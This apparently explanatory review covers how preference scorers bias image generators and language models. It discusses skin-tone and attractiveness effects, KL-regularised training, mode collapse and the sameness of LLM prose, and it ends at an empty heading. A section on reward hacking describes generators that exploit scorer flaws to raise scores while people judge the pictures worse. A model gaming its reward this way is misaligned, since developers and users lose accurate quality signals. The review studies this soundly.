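Xu also simulated a common use of scorers, generating several pictures and keeping the best. The table shows how far choosing the highest-scoring of four pictures shifted skin tone, compared with choosing at random. Shifts are in degrees on a scale from dermatology, and negative numbers mean darker skin. Twenty-six degrees is about one step on the six-step scale dermatologists use to classify skin.

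| Scorer | Generated faces | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | −26.1° | +0.2° (not significant) |
| HPSv2 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| PickScore | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| ImageReward | −0.2° (not significant) | −1.3° (not significant) |

Someone who tested only generated faces would have concluded that the LAION predictor strongly favours dark skin. Xu attributes this false result to how SDXL renders people with different skin tones. That can't fully explain the asymmetry, because it comes from comparing copies of the same picture. Perhaps the generated faces were too brightly lit, so darkening the skin improved them.

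As a control, Xu applied the same lightness changes to everything except the skin. The LAION predictor and PickScore penalised these changes about as much as before, so the penalty isn't specific to skin. But darkening a face and lightening its background both leave the face poorly matched to its surroundings, and the scorers may be penalising that mismatch. Changing the lightness of the whole photograph would test this. Xu instead shifted the colours of the whole photograph and blurred it. The LAION predictor penalised both changes, which suggests that mismatch isn't the only cause. The other scorers were less consistent. PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred photographs, and ImageReward gave higher scores to photographs with shifted colours.

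The same approach failed for bodies. Xu widened or narrowed people's torsos, but the edits also distorted the picture, and the scores followed the amount of distortion rather than body width. In a pilot with real photographs of 62 athletes, scores from the LAION predictor and HPSv2 were related to body shape, but neither relationship remained significant after adjusting for height, sex and sport. The closest evidence comes from face edits by Mannering and colleagues, in which making a face chubbier tended to lower its score from HPSv2.1 (a correlation of −0.58), MPS and HPSv3.

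### Why Xu's results do not refute the first audit

Xu says that the skin-tone results neither confirm nor refute the findings on race. People perceive race partly from hair and facial features, which a change in skin lightness doesn't alter. Abdel Magid and colleagues considered tracking skin tone but decided against it for this reason, and because lighting affects it so much. The strongest drift towards White faces also came from different scorers (HPS and ImageReward) than Xu's clearest reversal (the LAION predictor).

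Xu's figures for HPSv2 may slightly support the first audit. Xu calls the model's response to skin lightness negligible because the asymmetry on real faces is only +0.0022, but HPSv2's scores all lie close together. In experiments by Mannering and colleagues, HPSv2.1 scores for faces from the same generator and prompt had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02, so 0.0022 would be between a tenth and a quarter of that. HPSv2 also produced the largest shift on real faces in the table above, and it was towards lighter skin.

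Noise optimisation shows what happens when a developer pursues a score, which is what matters most to users. But it changes many features together, so it is unclear which of them raised the score. Matched sets hold more constant, but Xu's results call for caution about any finding that rests on generated faces. Changing skin lightness isolates one feature, but few features can be changed without altering the rest of the picture. The study of attractiveness is the only one of the three studies that tested people as well as scorers, so it has the best evidence about where an effect began.

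A useful next test would be to score the portraits in the Chicago Face Database. They show real people who reported their own race and were photographed in similar conditions, so the test wouldn't need generated or edited faces.

### From a rater's choice to a claim about quality

Suppose a rater sees two portraits made from the same prompt and picks the one with the prettier face. The dataset records the prompt, both pictures and the choice, but not the reason for it. A network trained on many such choices gives higher scores to the features that prettier faces share, so a developer who reports the average score as image quality is partly reporting how good-looking the people are. That error is the developer's, not the rater's, if the instructions were to click the preferred image.

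Cai and colleagues showed how directly preference labels affect a video generator's output. They built two datasets from the same pairs of pictures, each showing a man and a woman doing the same thing. In one dataset they always labelled the man's picture the winner, and in the other the woman's. They trained a scorer on each dataset, then used each scorer to train their video generator. The share of men in the videos rose from 90 to 98 percent with the scorer trained to prefer men and fell to 65 percent with the one trained to prefer women.

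It is less clear that raters caused the drift towards White faces. White people appear in 43 percent of the preferred pictures that Cai and colleagues analysed from HPSv2's dataset, but the generators may simply have produced many pictures of White people. CLIP also caused some drift, although it was not trained on preferences.

Changing the instructions given to annotators seems to reduce how much a model's scores depend on attractiveness. ImageReward's instructions put the least weight on personal taste, and its annotators rated each picture on several criteria before ranking it. Its scores depend less on attractiveness than those of the other preference models, and the dependence disappeared when Mannering and colleagues gave the model detailed captions. The scorers differ in other ways too, so the instructions may not fully explain the difference.

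Mannering and colleagues also tried correcting the scores afterwards. They estimated a face's attractiveness A with another model and replaced the score S with S + β₀A + β₁, choosing the two constants so that the new score contained as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the old one. For HPSv3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09.

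The correction depends on an accurate estimate of attractiveness. Alvero and colleagues tested three automatic measures, two of which were trained on the same datasets as this estimate, and found correlations of only 0.48 to 0.61 with people's ratings. The correction can also remove information about quality. A generated face with misshapen eyes is unattractive because the generator drew it badly, and the correction would wrongly raise its score.

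## Loss of variety when image generators are trained on a score

Even a scorer with no bias about faces or skin could make a generator's pictures more alike. Training on a score magnifies small preferences, so a generator can end up producing one style nearly all the time even though raters only slightly prefer it. Researchers call a severe loss of variety "mode collapse", where a mode is a cluster of similar pictures that the generator tends to produce.

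### How a generator learns from a score

An image generator turns random noise into a picture through a series of denoising steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, train one by trial and error. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of pictures and a scorer rates each of them. The method then calculates each picture's advantage, which measures how far it is above or below the rest of the group:

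advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

An optimiser adjusts the generator's weights to make steps leading to pictures with a positive advantage more likely and steps leading to other pictures less likely. The generator then makes new pictures and the process repeats. Generators of this type normally take each step deterministically, so the team adds randomness to every step in order to try alternatives and calculate how likely each one was.

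Another method, DRaFT, calculates which small change to the weights would raise the score fastest, rather than finding it by trial and error. Noise optimisation does a similar calculation for the starting noise of a single picture.

Without a restraint, either method can push a generator far from anything it used to produce. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for departing from the reference model, which is the generator as it was before this training. The standard objective is to maximise

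average score − β × KL(trained model, reference model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln[p(x) / p_ref(x)] over the pictures the trained model produces, where p(x) is the trained model's probability of producing picture x and p_ref(x) is the reference model's. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the trained model concentrates on pictures that the reference model rarely produces. The constant β sets how heavily training penalizes departures from the reference model.

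This objective has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Fix the prompt and treat every p(x) as a number to choose, on condition that they add up to 1. At the best choice, shifting a little probability from one picture to another gains nothing, which requires that for every picture

r(x) − β × (ln[p(x) / p_ref(x)] + 1) + λ = 0

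Here r(x) is the picture's score and λ is a constant that enforces the condition. Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = p_ref(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The ideal trained model is therefore the reference model with each picture's probability multiplied by exp(score/β). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out the consequence for variety: a difference in score, divided by β, becomes an exponential difference in probability.

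### From 55 percent to 98 percent

Suppose a generator answers the prompt "a fox" with a photograph half the time and a watercolour half the time, and 55 percent of raters prefer the photograph. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that preference into a score gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β at 0.05, training multiplies the ratio of photographs to watercolours by exp(0.20/0.05), or about 55, so about 98 percent of the trained model's foxes are photographs.

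A larger β makes the result less extreme.

| β | Share of photographs after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9999% |

At a β of 1, the output matches the raters' choices. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule that an option's probability is proportional to p_ref × s^(1/β), where s is the share of raters who prefer it. A β of 0.05 raises the shares to the 20th power. Slocum et al. put the usual range of β for language models at 0.01 to 0.1. Among image projects, *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses 0.01 for text-to-image generation, and *Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports good results with 0.001.

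The table doesn't give those settings directly, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Flow-GRPO also rescales the scores within each group. In a group with equal numbers of photographs and watercolours, the photographs would get an advantage of +1 and the watercolours −1, whether 55 or 90 percent of raters preferred photographs. In a real group, other differences between the pictures would weaken this effect.

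The example also assumes that the scorer has learned the raters' preference exactly, that all pictures in a style have the same score, and that training reaches the ideal solution. If scores vary within each style, a small β gives most weight to the highest-scoring pictures, so the less popular style could end up with the larger share if its best examples scored high enough. The result also depends on the starting shares. If only 10 percent of the foxes had been photographs before training, a β of 0.05 would raise their share to 86 percent.

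### Separate scores and sameness across a set

The scorer rates each picture alone, and the objective averages the scores. Four copies of a portrait that scores 9 therefore get the same average as four different portraits that each score 9. The score doesn't discourage the generator from concentrating on a few pictures, though the KL penalty does.

Loss of variety matters because image generators often show users several pictures at once. Suppose 55 percent of users always want a photograph of a fox and 45 percent always want a watercolour. Training optimises for the case where each user sees one picture, and there the trained model satisfies 55 percent of users, compared with 50 percent for the original model. If each user sees four pictures and needs only one in the right style, the trained model satisfies 58 percent and the original model 94 percent.

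Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe how scoring pictures singly leads to collapse during training. They divide a generator's output into kinds of picture, for example by composition or lighting, and show that without a penalty the share w of each kind changes at the rate

w × (average score of that kind − average score of all pictures)

If one kind of image scores slightly above average, its share keeps growing until it is the only kind left. For the foxes, the ratio of photographs to watercolours grows by about 22 percent per unit of training time. After 20 units it reaches 55 to 1, the ratio that a β of 0.05 gives, but it continues to rise.

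Stopping early would have the same effect as a penalty in this simplified model, but the Flow-GRPO team found that the two were not equivalent in practice. With a suitable penalty, the generator took longer to train, but it kept its image quality and eventually reached the same high reward as one trained without the penalty.

DiverseGRPO's second diagnosis is that Flow-GRPO's penalty is weakest in the early denoising steps, which affect variety most. The team generated sets of pictures that shared their early steps and then diverged, and measured how similar the results were. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66 percent of the change in variety, since these steps settle the overall layout. But Flow-GRPO divides the penalty at each step by the variance of the noise, which is largest early on, so the penalty is strongest when only fine detail remains.

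### DiverseGRPO's remedy and results

The method addresses both problems. To reward variety, it measures how different the pictures in a group look, using DreamSim, a model of human judgments of visual similarity. It sorts the pictures into clusters and gives each one a bonus of √(N/n), where N is the number of pictures for the prompt and n is the number in its cluster. If 12 of 16 elephant pictures show the animal from the front and four show it from the side, each front view gets a bonus of 1.15 and each side view gets 2. The method then adds 0.7 times the bonus to the quality score. To fix the timing, it penalises departures from the reference model only during the first four steps, without dividing by the noise variance.

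The team compared this with Flow-GRPO on two generators and two rewards. In the table, diversity is the average DreamSim distance between pictures, and ImageReward, which neither method trained on, measures quality.

| Generator and reward | Diversity, Flow-GRPO | Diversity, DiverseGRPO | ImageReward, Flow-GRPO | ImageReward, DiverseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 1.365 | 1.401 |
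| Flux Dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 1.350 | 1.396 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 1.304 | 1.324 |

Diversity was 14 to 19 percent higher, and quality, as measured by PickScore, rose by 0.2 to 0.3 percent in all three comparisons. In one training run, a side view of an elephant appeared at step 720, and the generator kept producing such views afterward.

DreamSim supplied both the bonus and the main measure of success, so some of the gain may come from training on the same measure used for testing. FID avoids this problem because it uses a different network to compare the trained generator's pictures with the original generator's. That distance was 9 to 23 percent smaller with DiverseGRPO.

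The choice of baseline is a bigger limitation. The team ran Flow-GRPO without its KL penalty because the penalty slows quality gains so much. The results therefore show that DiverseGRPO preserves more variety than Flow-GRPO without the penalty, but not that it preserves more than Flow-GRPO with it. The comparison also omits the diversity of the generators before this training. Variety still fell during training with DiverseGRPO, though more slowly.

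### Rising aesthetic scores and falling held-out scores

If a generator's pictures are really improving, scorers not used in its training should usually give them higher scores too. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference*, tested this with the LAION predictor as the reward. They trained four fast generators with DRaFT and with their own method, FAV, and compared versions with about the same aesthetic score.

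FAV moves each generated picture towards pictures from the reference model, towards a higher score, and away from the generator's other pictures. The generator then learns to produce the adjusted pictures directly.

| Generator | HPSv2 before | After DRaFT | After FAV | Diversity before | After DRaFT | After FAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 25.28 | 24.74 | 25.14 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
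| Drifting model | 25.36 | 24.37 | 24.89 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| iMM | 25.67 | 24.98 | 25.55 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| iMeanFlow | 26.14 | 25.00 | 26.01 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The aesthetic score rose in every case. For iMeanFlow, the average rose from 4.80 to about 6.6, and only about one in 3,800 of the web images that Schuhmann filtered scored that high. DRaFT lowered both HPSv2 and diversity for all four generators. FAV avoided most of the HPSv2 loss for three of them and about half of it for the drifting model, but diversity still fell by 10 to 17 percent.

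Optimising for a score can make images worse even when no model is being trained. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, adjusted the starting noise of individual animal pictures for 500 steps to raise their LAION score. With no restraint on the noise, the LAION score rose, but the HPSv2 and ImageReward scores fell steadily and the pictures developed cartoon-like flaws.

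Penalties that keep the noise's overall size or average normal did not fully solve the problem, because noise can pass those checks and still contain a pattern. Hwang and colleagues added a check on how the noise's energy is spread across frequencies, which detects patterns such as a checkerboard. With both checks, the pictures scored higher on all three scoring models than with the earlier penalties.

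Held-out scorers are only a partial substitute for people. When HPSv2 falls and the LAION score rises, the two scorers are rating the new pictures differently, and HPSv2 has strong biases of its own. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, show the same pattern with HPSv2.1 as the reward. Training Flux Dev with Flow-GRPO raised its HPSv2.1 score from 0.310 to 0.367. The average score from a separate aesthetic predictor fell from 6.42 to 5.89, and a measure of how many requested art styles the generator could produce fell from 0.179 to 0.044. ImageReward rose slightly, so someone who checked only that scorer would have missed both declines.

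### Flaws, favourites and unmeasured variety

Researchers often describe all of this as reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the term as optimising an imperfect stand-in for a goal until performance on the real goal gets worse. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) applies it to cases where scores rise but people judge the pictures worse. The Flow-GRPO team and Chen et al. also include lost variety. But pictures can become worse, or more alike, for several reasons that call for different remedies.

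A generator exploits a flaw in a scorer when it earns high scores with pictures that raters would not prefer. The cartoon-like animals are one example. Chen and colleagues describe another, in which HPSv2.1 scores overly smooth, glossy pictures higher than people do. A more accurate scorer would reduce this problem.

A more accurate scorer would not make the fox images more varied, because the scorer already predicts the raters' choices correctly. People comparing a photograph with a watercolour would choose the photograph 55 percent of the time. The objective turns that narrow majority into nearly all of the generator's output, so the developer has to change the objective or raise β.

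A generator can also lose variety that the scorer never measured. Suppose raters don't care which way a fox faces. Left-facing and right-facing foxes then have equal scores, and the formula keeps them in their original proportions. If the generator ends up drawing only left-facing foxes, the raters' preferences don't explain it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses one possible cause, for rewards that only distinguish valid from invalid outputs. If the network can't represent the ideal mixture and β is small, the best solution it can represent may produce only a handful of the valid outputs. Chance probably also contributes. If the left-facing foxes in an early group happen to be better drawn, training makes left-facing foxes more common, and later groups contain fewer right-facing ones.

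In Flow-GRPO's experiment with PickScore, visual variety collapsed without the KL penalty, although measures of image quality did not fall. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) likewise found relatively little reward hacking, as measured by other quality scorers, when PickScore was the reward. It therefore seems unlikely that variety was lost because the generator exploited flaws in the scorer. To choose between the other two explanations, researchers could ask people to compare the kinds of picture that disappeared with the kinds that remained. If people consistently preferred the kinds that remained, that would mean the generator had converged on a favourite. If they were indifferent, it would mean the generator had lost something the scorer never measured.

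### Whether the loss is inevitable

The usual objective itself causes some loss of variety. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) notes that with no penalty, the best strategy is to produce only the majority's choice. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that even with a weak penalty, successful training should produce collapse.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward and argues that the penalty only counteracts it. The formula supports the second account, because removing the penalty makes the collapse complete. But Slocum and colleagues are right that β controls both how close the model stays to the reference and how spread out its output is. They propose a separate coefficient for each. Setting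 the coefficient for spread to 1 would give 55 percent photographs in the fox example, however strongly the model is pulled towards the reference.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also proves that with any positive β, the ideal model can still produce every output that the reference model could. This guarantee is weak, because at a β of 0.01 the fox generator would produce a watercolour only about once in 500 million pictures.

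Training doesn't always reduce variety. If the favoured pictures were initially rare, a moderate shift towards them makes the output more balanced. For example, when Cai and colleagues trained with HPSv2.1, the share of men in their videos moved closer to half.

Developers can also change what the objective rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the scores of good but rare outputs until the ideal model produces them as often as common good ones. They report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and a chemistry model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by its probability, so that common outcomes earn less.

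The method in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) weakens the divergence penalty for pictures that score above average and strengthens it for the rest. The reward was CLIP's measure of how well a picture fits the prompt, which rose from 29.3 to 33.0 for Stable Diffusion 3. Diversity was 5.08 before training and 5.13 afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. A method with a fixed penalty raised the reward to 31.4 and reduced diversity to 3.86. This is good evidence that a score can rise without a loss of variety, but fit to the prompt is less a matter of taste than beauty is.

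Chen and colleagues used a reward closer to taste. They noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt made HPSv2.1 score glossy pictures lower, and trained a correction that shifts the scorer's representation of the prompt in a similar way. Flux Dev's HPSv2.1 score still rose, to 0.343, and its coverage of requested styles rose from 0.179 to 0.253. But their test names the wanted style in each prompt, so a generator could do well on it and still produce the same photograph every time the prompt is just "a fox".

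Severe collapse therefore looks avoidable, though avoiding it usually means accepting a lower score or longer training. How much variety a developer should preserve depends partly on why raters disagreed. Slocum and colleagues point out that favouring the majority can be useful when disagreement comes from random error, because it cancels out mistakes, as a vote does. If the 45 percent who chose the watercolour had clicked the wrong button, a generator that made 98 percent photographs would serve them well, but if they wanted watercolours, it would fail nearly half its users.

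## Preference training and the sameness of language-model prose

Developers train language models on preference scores much as they train image generators, and the models' writing similarly lacks variety. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four current models for a story 20,000 times, using only the prompt "write a story" or a close variant. Half the stories featured a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias. Of all the stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words, including "keeper", "Mara" and "clockmaker".

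### How alike the models write

"Elias" is about 900 times as common in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. Names also recur when the prompt supplies some of the content, though a bare request for a story is an extreme case because the model has to invent everything. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write stories in four languages, with five pictograms to work into each story. When the choice of names was left to the models, two characters drawn at random from one model's stories shared a name 7.3 percent of the time. In the French stories, 16.6 percent of the characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7 percent of babies born in France.

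*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of requests. The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real conversations with a chatbot, chose 100 for testing, and had 25 models answer each one 50 times at settings that allow considerable randomness. They measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

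To show that 0.8 is high, Jiang and colleagues point out that answers to different queries have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers on the same topic would be more similar than that. They looked at pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. In one of the original experiments, 61 percent of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8. The models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also says that its comparison with answers to different queries is not a matched baseline.

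The two teams also disagree about the original paper's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two clusters of answers, one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of their own 750 answers and in 90.2 percent of 2,150 answers that Jiang's team shared with them. Weaving appeared in only 3.3 percent of the shared answers. One favourite with many rare alternatives is arguably a more concentrated pattern than two clusters. But answers about time were among the least varied of those for the 12 topics Schaeffer's team tried.

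Neither team compared the models with people answering the same prompts, and people have also been calling time a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but did not use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The evidence from fiction offers a stronger comparison with people. Novels and birth registers are imperfect comparisons, but no plausible correction would make it normal to choose the name Elias a quarter of the time.

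### Typicality bias

Why would training on people's preferences produce this? Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text over equally good but less usual text. They cite research in psychology which found that people tend to like what they have seen before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They model the score that raters' choices imply as

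score = true quality + α × ln p_ref(text)

Here p_ref(text) is the probability that the reference model gives the text after the prompt, and serves as a measure of how typical it is. If α is zero, raters don't care about typicality. If it is positive, they favour the more typical of two equally good texts. (The full model has another term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two answers.)

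To estimate α, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. The answer to which a base model, which has learned only to predict text, assigned a higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when the difference in typicality was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

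This is good evidence that helpfulness ratings correlate with typicality, but weaker evidence that typicality is a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may find the clearer one more probable, so it would help to match the pairs on clarity as well. Zhang and colleagues checked four other preference datasets and found that the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. They didn't match those pairs on quality, and in one dataset GPT-4 made the choices instead of people.

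The effect on a trained model follows from the formula for the ideal result of reward training, in which each output's probability is p_ref × exp(score/β), rescaled. Putting the new score into it gives

p(text) ∝ p_ref(text)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Training therefore raises the reference model's probabilities to a power above 1. Suppose a story could begin in three equally good ways, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is twice β, the power is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The third opening has lost three quarters of its share, though no rater thinks it is worse on its merits. Unlike in the fox example, where a small majority for photographs crowded out watercolours, this narrowing requires only that raters prefer the more familiar opening.

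Zhang and colleagues estimated an α of 0.57 from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole text, so the estimate must be divided by the number of tokens. For answers of 100 tokens, α becomes 0.0057, and with a β of 0.05 the power is only about 1.1. Without this conversion, the power would be 12.4 and the first opening would take 99.8 percent. Even a power of 1.1 can matter, because whole answers differ enormously in probability. An answer that was 1,000 times as likely as another would become about 2,000 times as likely. But the estimate doesn't show that typicality bias causes most of the sameness.

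### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

A preference model can also overvalue features that have little to do with either quality or familiarity. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to contain more of it, then rewrite the results to reverse the change. Both versions in each pair had therefore been rewritten, so any side effects of rewriting would largely cancel. Three people judged each pair, and the team compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models.

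Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4 percent of the time, and for jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time. The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5 percent of pairs, but they disagreed with people in only about 15 percent, so people evidently liked the lists too. A strong preference for a surface feature is therefore not always an error. The 39.4 percent figure would be easier to interpret if compared with how often a fourth person disagrees with the majority of the other three.

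All four reward models had learned from the same collection of preference data, so the team looked there for the cause. When only one answer in a pair used a list, the preferred answer was the one with the list 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so the reward model had apparently amplified a slight tendency in its data.

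Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the padded or vague version always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and their performance on a general benchmark for reward models stayed about the same. The improvement is modest, and the method requires developers to know which features to look for. Most people would not have thought to check for a preference for stories about lighthouses.

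### Scoring answers that raters disagree about

Jiang and colleagues also tested scorers on contested answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human choices for each of 500 pairs, then compared these with scores from six leading reward models and from language models acting as judges. The scorers' correlation with average human ratings fell substantially among answers of similar average quality, and it also fell among answers that divided the raters.

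Some of this decline would happen with any imperfect scorer. When the answers in a set have nearly the same average rating, small errors can scramble their order. The averages of divisive answers also contain more sampling noise. The team could split the 25 raters into two groups and check how well one group's averages predict the other's on the same answers. If that correlation fell just as far, the scorers would be doing about as well as people can. Either way, the average is a poor target for a divisive answer, as it was for the image that half the raters gave a 1 and half a 10.

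*Beyond Correctness* (2025), by ByteDance's Seed team and the M-A-P research group, tests scorers on creative writing. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, from poems and scripts to advertising copy. The team removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and pairs with large differences in length. Eleven trained evaluators then graded texts from 0 to 3, giving a 3 for genuine creativity and a 2 for competent but predictable work. The team kept a pair if at least two of three evaluators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least a point.

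Four standard reward models, which output only a score, picked the better text 52.7 percent of the time on average, when guessing would give 50. Language models acting as judges did so 53.9 percent of the time. *Beyond Correctness* concludes that current preference training mainly teaches models to detect errors. The low accuracy is striking because the selection rule had already removed many of the most contested pairs. But four models are a small sample, and one of them was built to grade mathematics. That model's English results are also nearly identical to another model's in every genre, which may be a copying error.

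One reward model did much better, scoring 81.8 percent in English and 73.3 percent in Chinese. *Beyond Correctness* attributes this to the model's design, in which it writes out its reasoning before choosing. But two other reward models with the same design scored only between 50 and 63 percent, and the judges that reasoned at length did no better than those that didn't. Something else about the best model, perhaps its training data, must explain much of its lead. The length matching also seems to have been loose, because the lengths of the preferred English texts vary three times as much as those of the rejected ones. This could have helped or hurt a scorer that responds to length.

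### Fine-tuning, shared data and templates

Typicality bias in preference data can't directly explain variety that a model loses before preference training. Most language models first go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of one model, Tulu 3, as one minus the average similarity between poems. Variety was 45.4 percent for the base model, 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 percent after preference training. Each stage roughly halved the variety, so the larger absolute loss came during supervised fine-tuning.

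In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that the stage at which variety collapses depends on the training data. They studied Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and intermediate versions. The Think version was trained on about 2.3 million worked answers by two other language models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and was trained on a wider range of sources. The table shows the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

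| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Preference training appears to reduce variety very little in Think, probably because little was left to lose. In Instruct, training on broader examples restored some variety, and preference training then removed much of that gain. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent of the base model's variety.

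Stories lost 63 percent of their variety in both Think and Instruct, yet a language model acting as judge preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97 percent of the time. The versions that skipped the first two stages kept nearly all their variety but won only about half their comparisons. Better stories may therefore require some loss of variety, though the judge was also preference-trained and may favor the same qualities as the models that wrote the stories. By one measure, the stories' vocabulary and phrasing became much more varied while their meanings grew more similar.

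Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that imitation does not inherently make a model less varied. They measure variety by the probability that two independent answers to a prompt are the same. For the three story openings, this probability is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38, before training and about 0.64 afterwards. They prove that a model's probability differs from that of the text it imitates by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions. A model that imitates closely enough must therefore be about as varied as the text.

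They fine-tuned four models on people's survey answers and computer programs. Some started with too little variety and others with too much, and more data moved both towards the human level. They did not test fiction, but the result fits the Olmo findings. A model should become about as varied as the sources it imitates, so imitating two language models should leave it narrower than imitating many people would. More data would not help preference training in the same way, because recruiting more raters does not remove a bias they share.

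Shared data is an obvious explanation for why models from different companies choose the same names, but training must have amplified the pattern in Olmo 3, because it was uncommon at every stage. Hamilton and Mimno searched the model's published data and found that the 11 favourite words are rare in its web text. Fewer than 4 percent of the 78,958 stories used later in training contained any of them. The share was 3.0 percent in the supervised examples, 8.0 percent in the preferred stories from the preference data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement-learning data. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that many of the other stories contain adult material or copyrighted characters, which models learn to avoid, leaving lighthouse keepers as a safe choice.

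These counts fit poorly with the simplest version of typicality bias, since "Elara" is not a typical word on the web. But a word can be rare overall and still be likely after the prompt "write a story", and the reference model for preference training is usually already fine-tuned. Counting lighthouses in stories from each published version of Olmo 3 would show in which version they become common. Comparing the preferred and rejected stories in the preference data would show whether stories with lighthouses were preferred more often.

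The format of a conversation may also affect variety. *The Price of Format* (Yun et al., 2025), which Karouzos et al. and Zhang et al. both cite, attributes some loss of variety to chat templates, the fixed markers around each turn. Karouzos et al. tested a different part of the format by making the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning. Accuracy fell, but variety hardly changed on most tasks.

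### What the remedies recover

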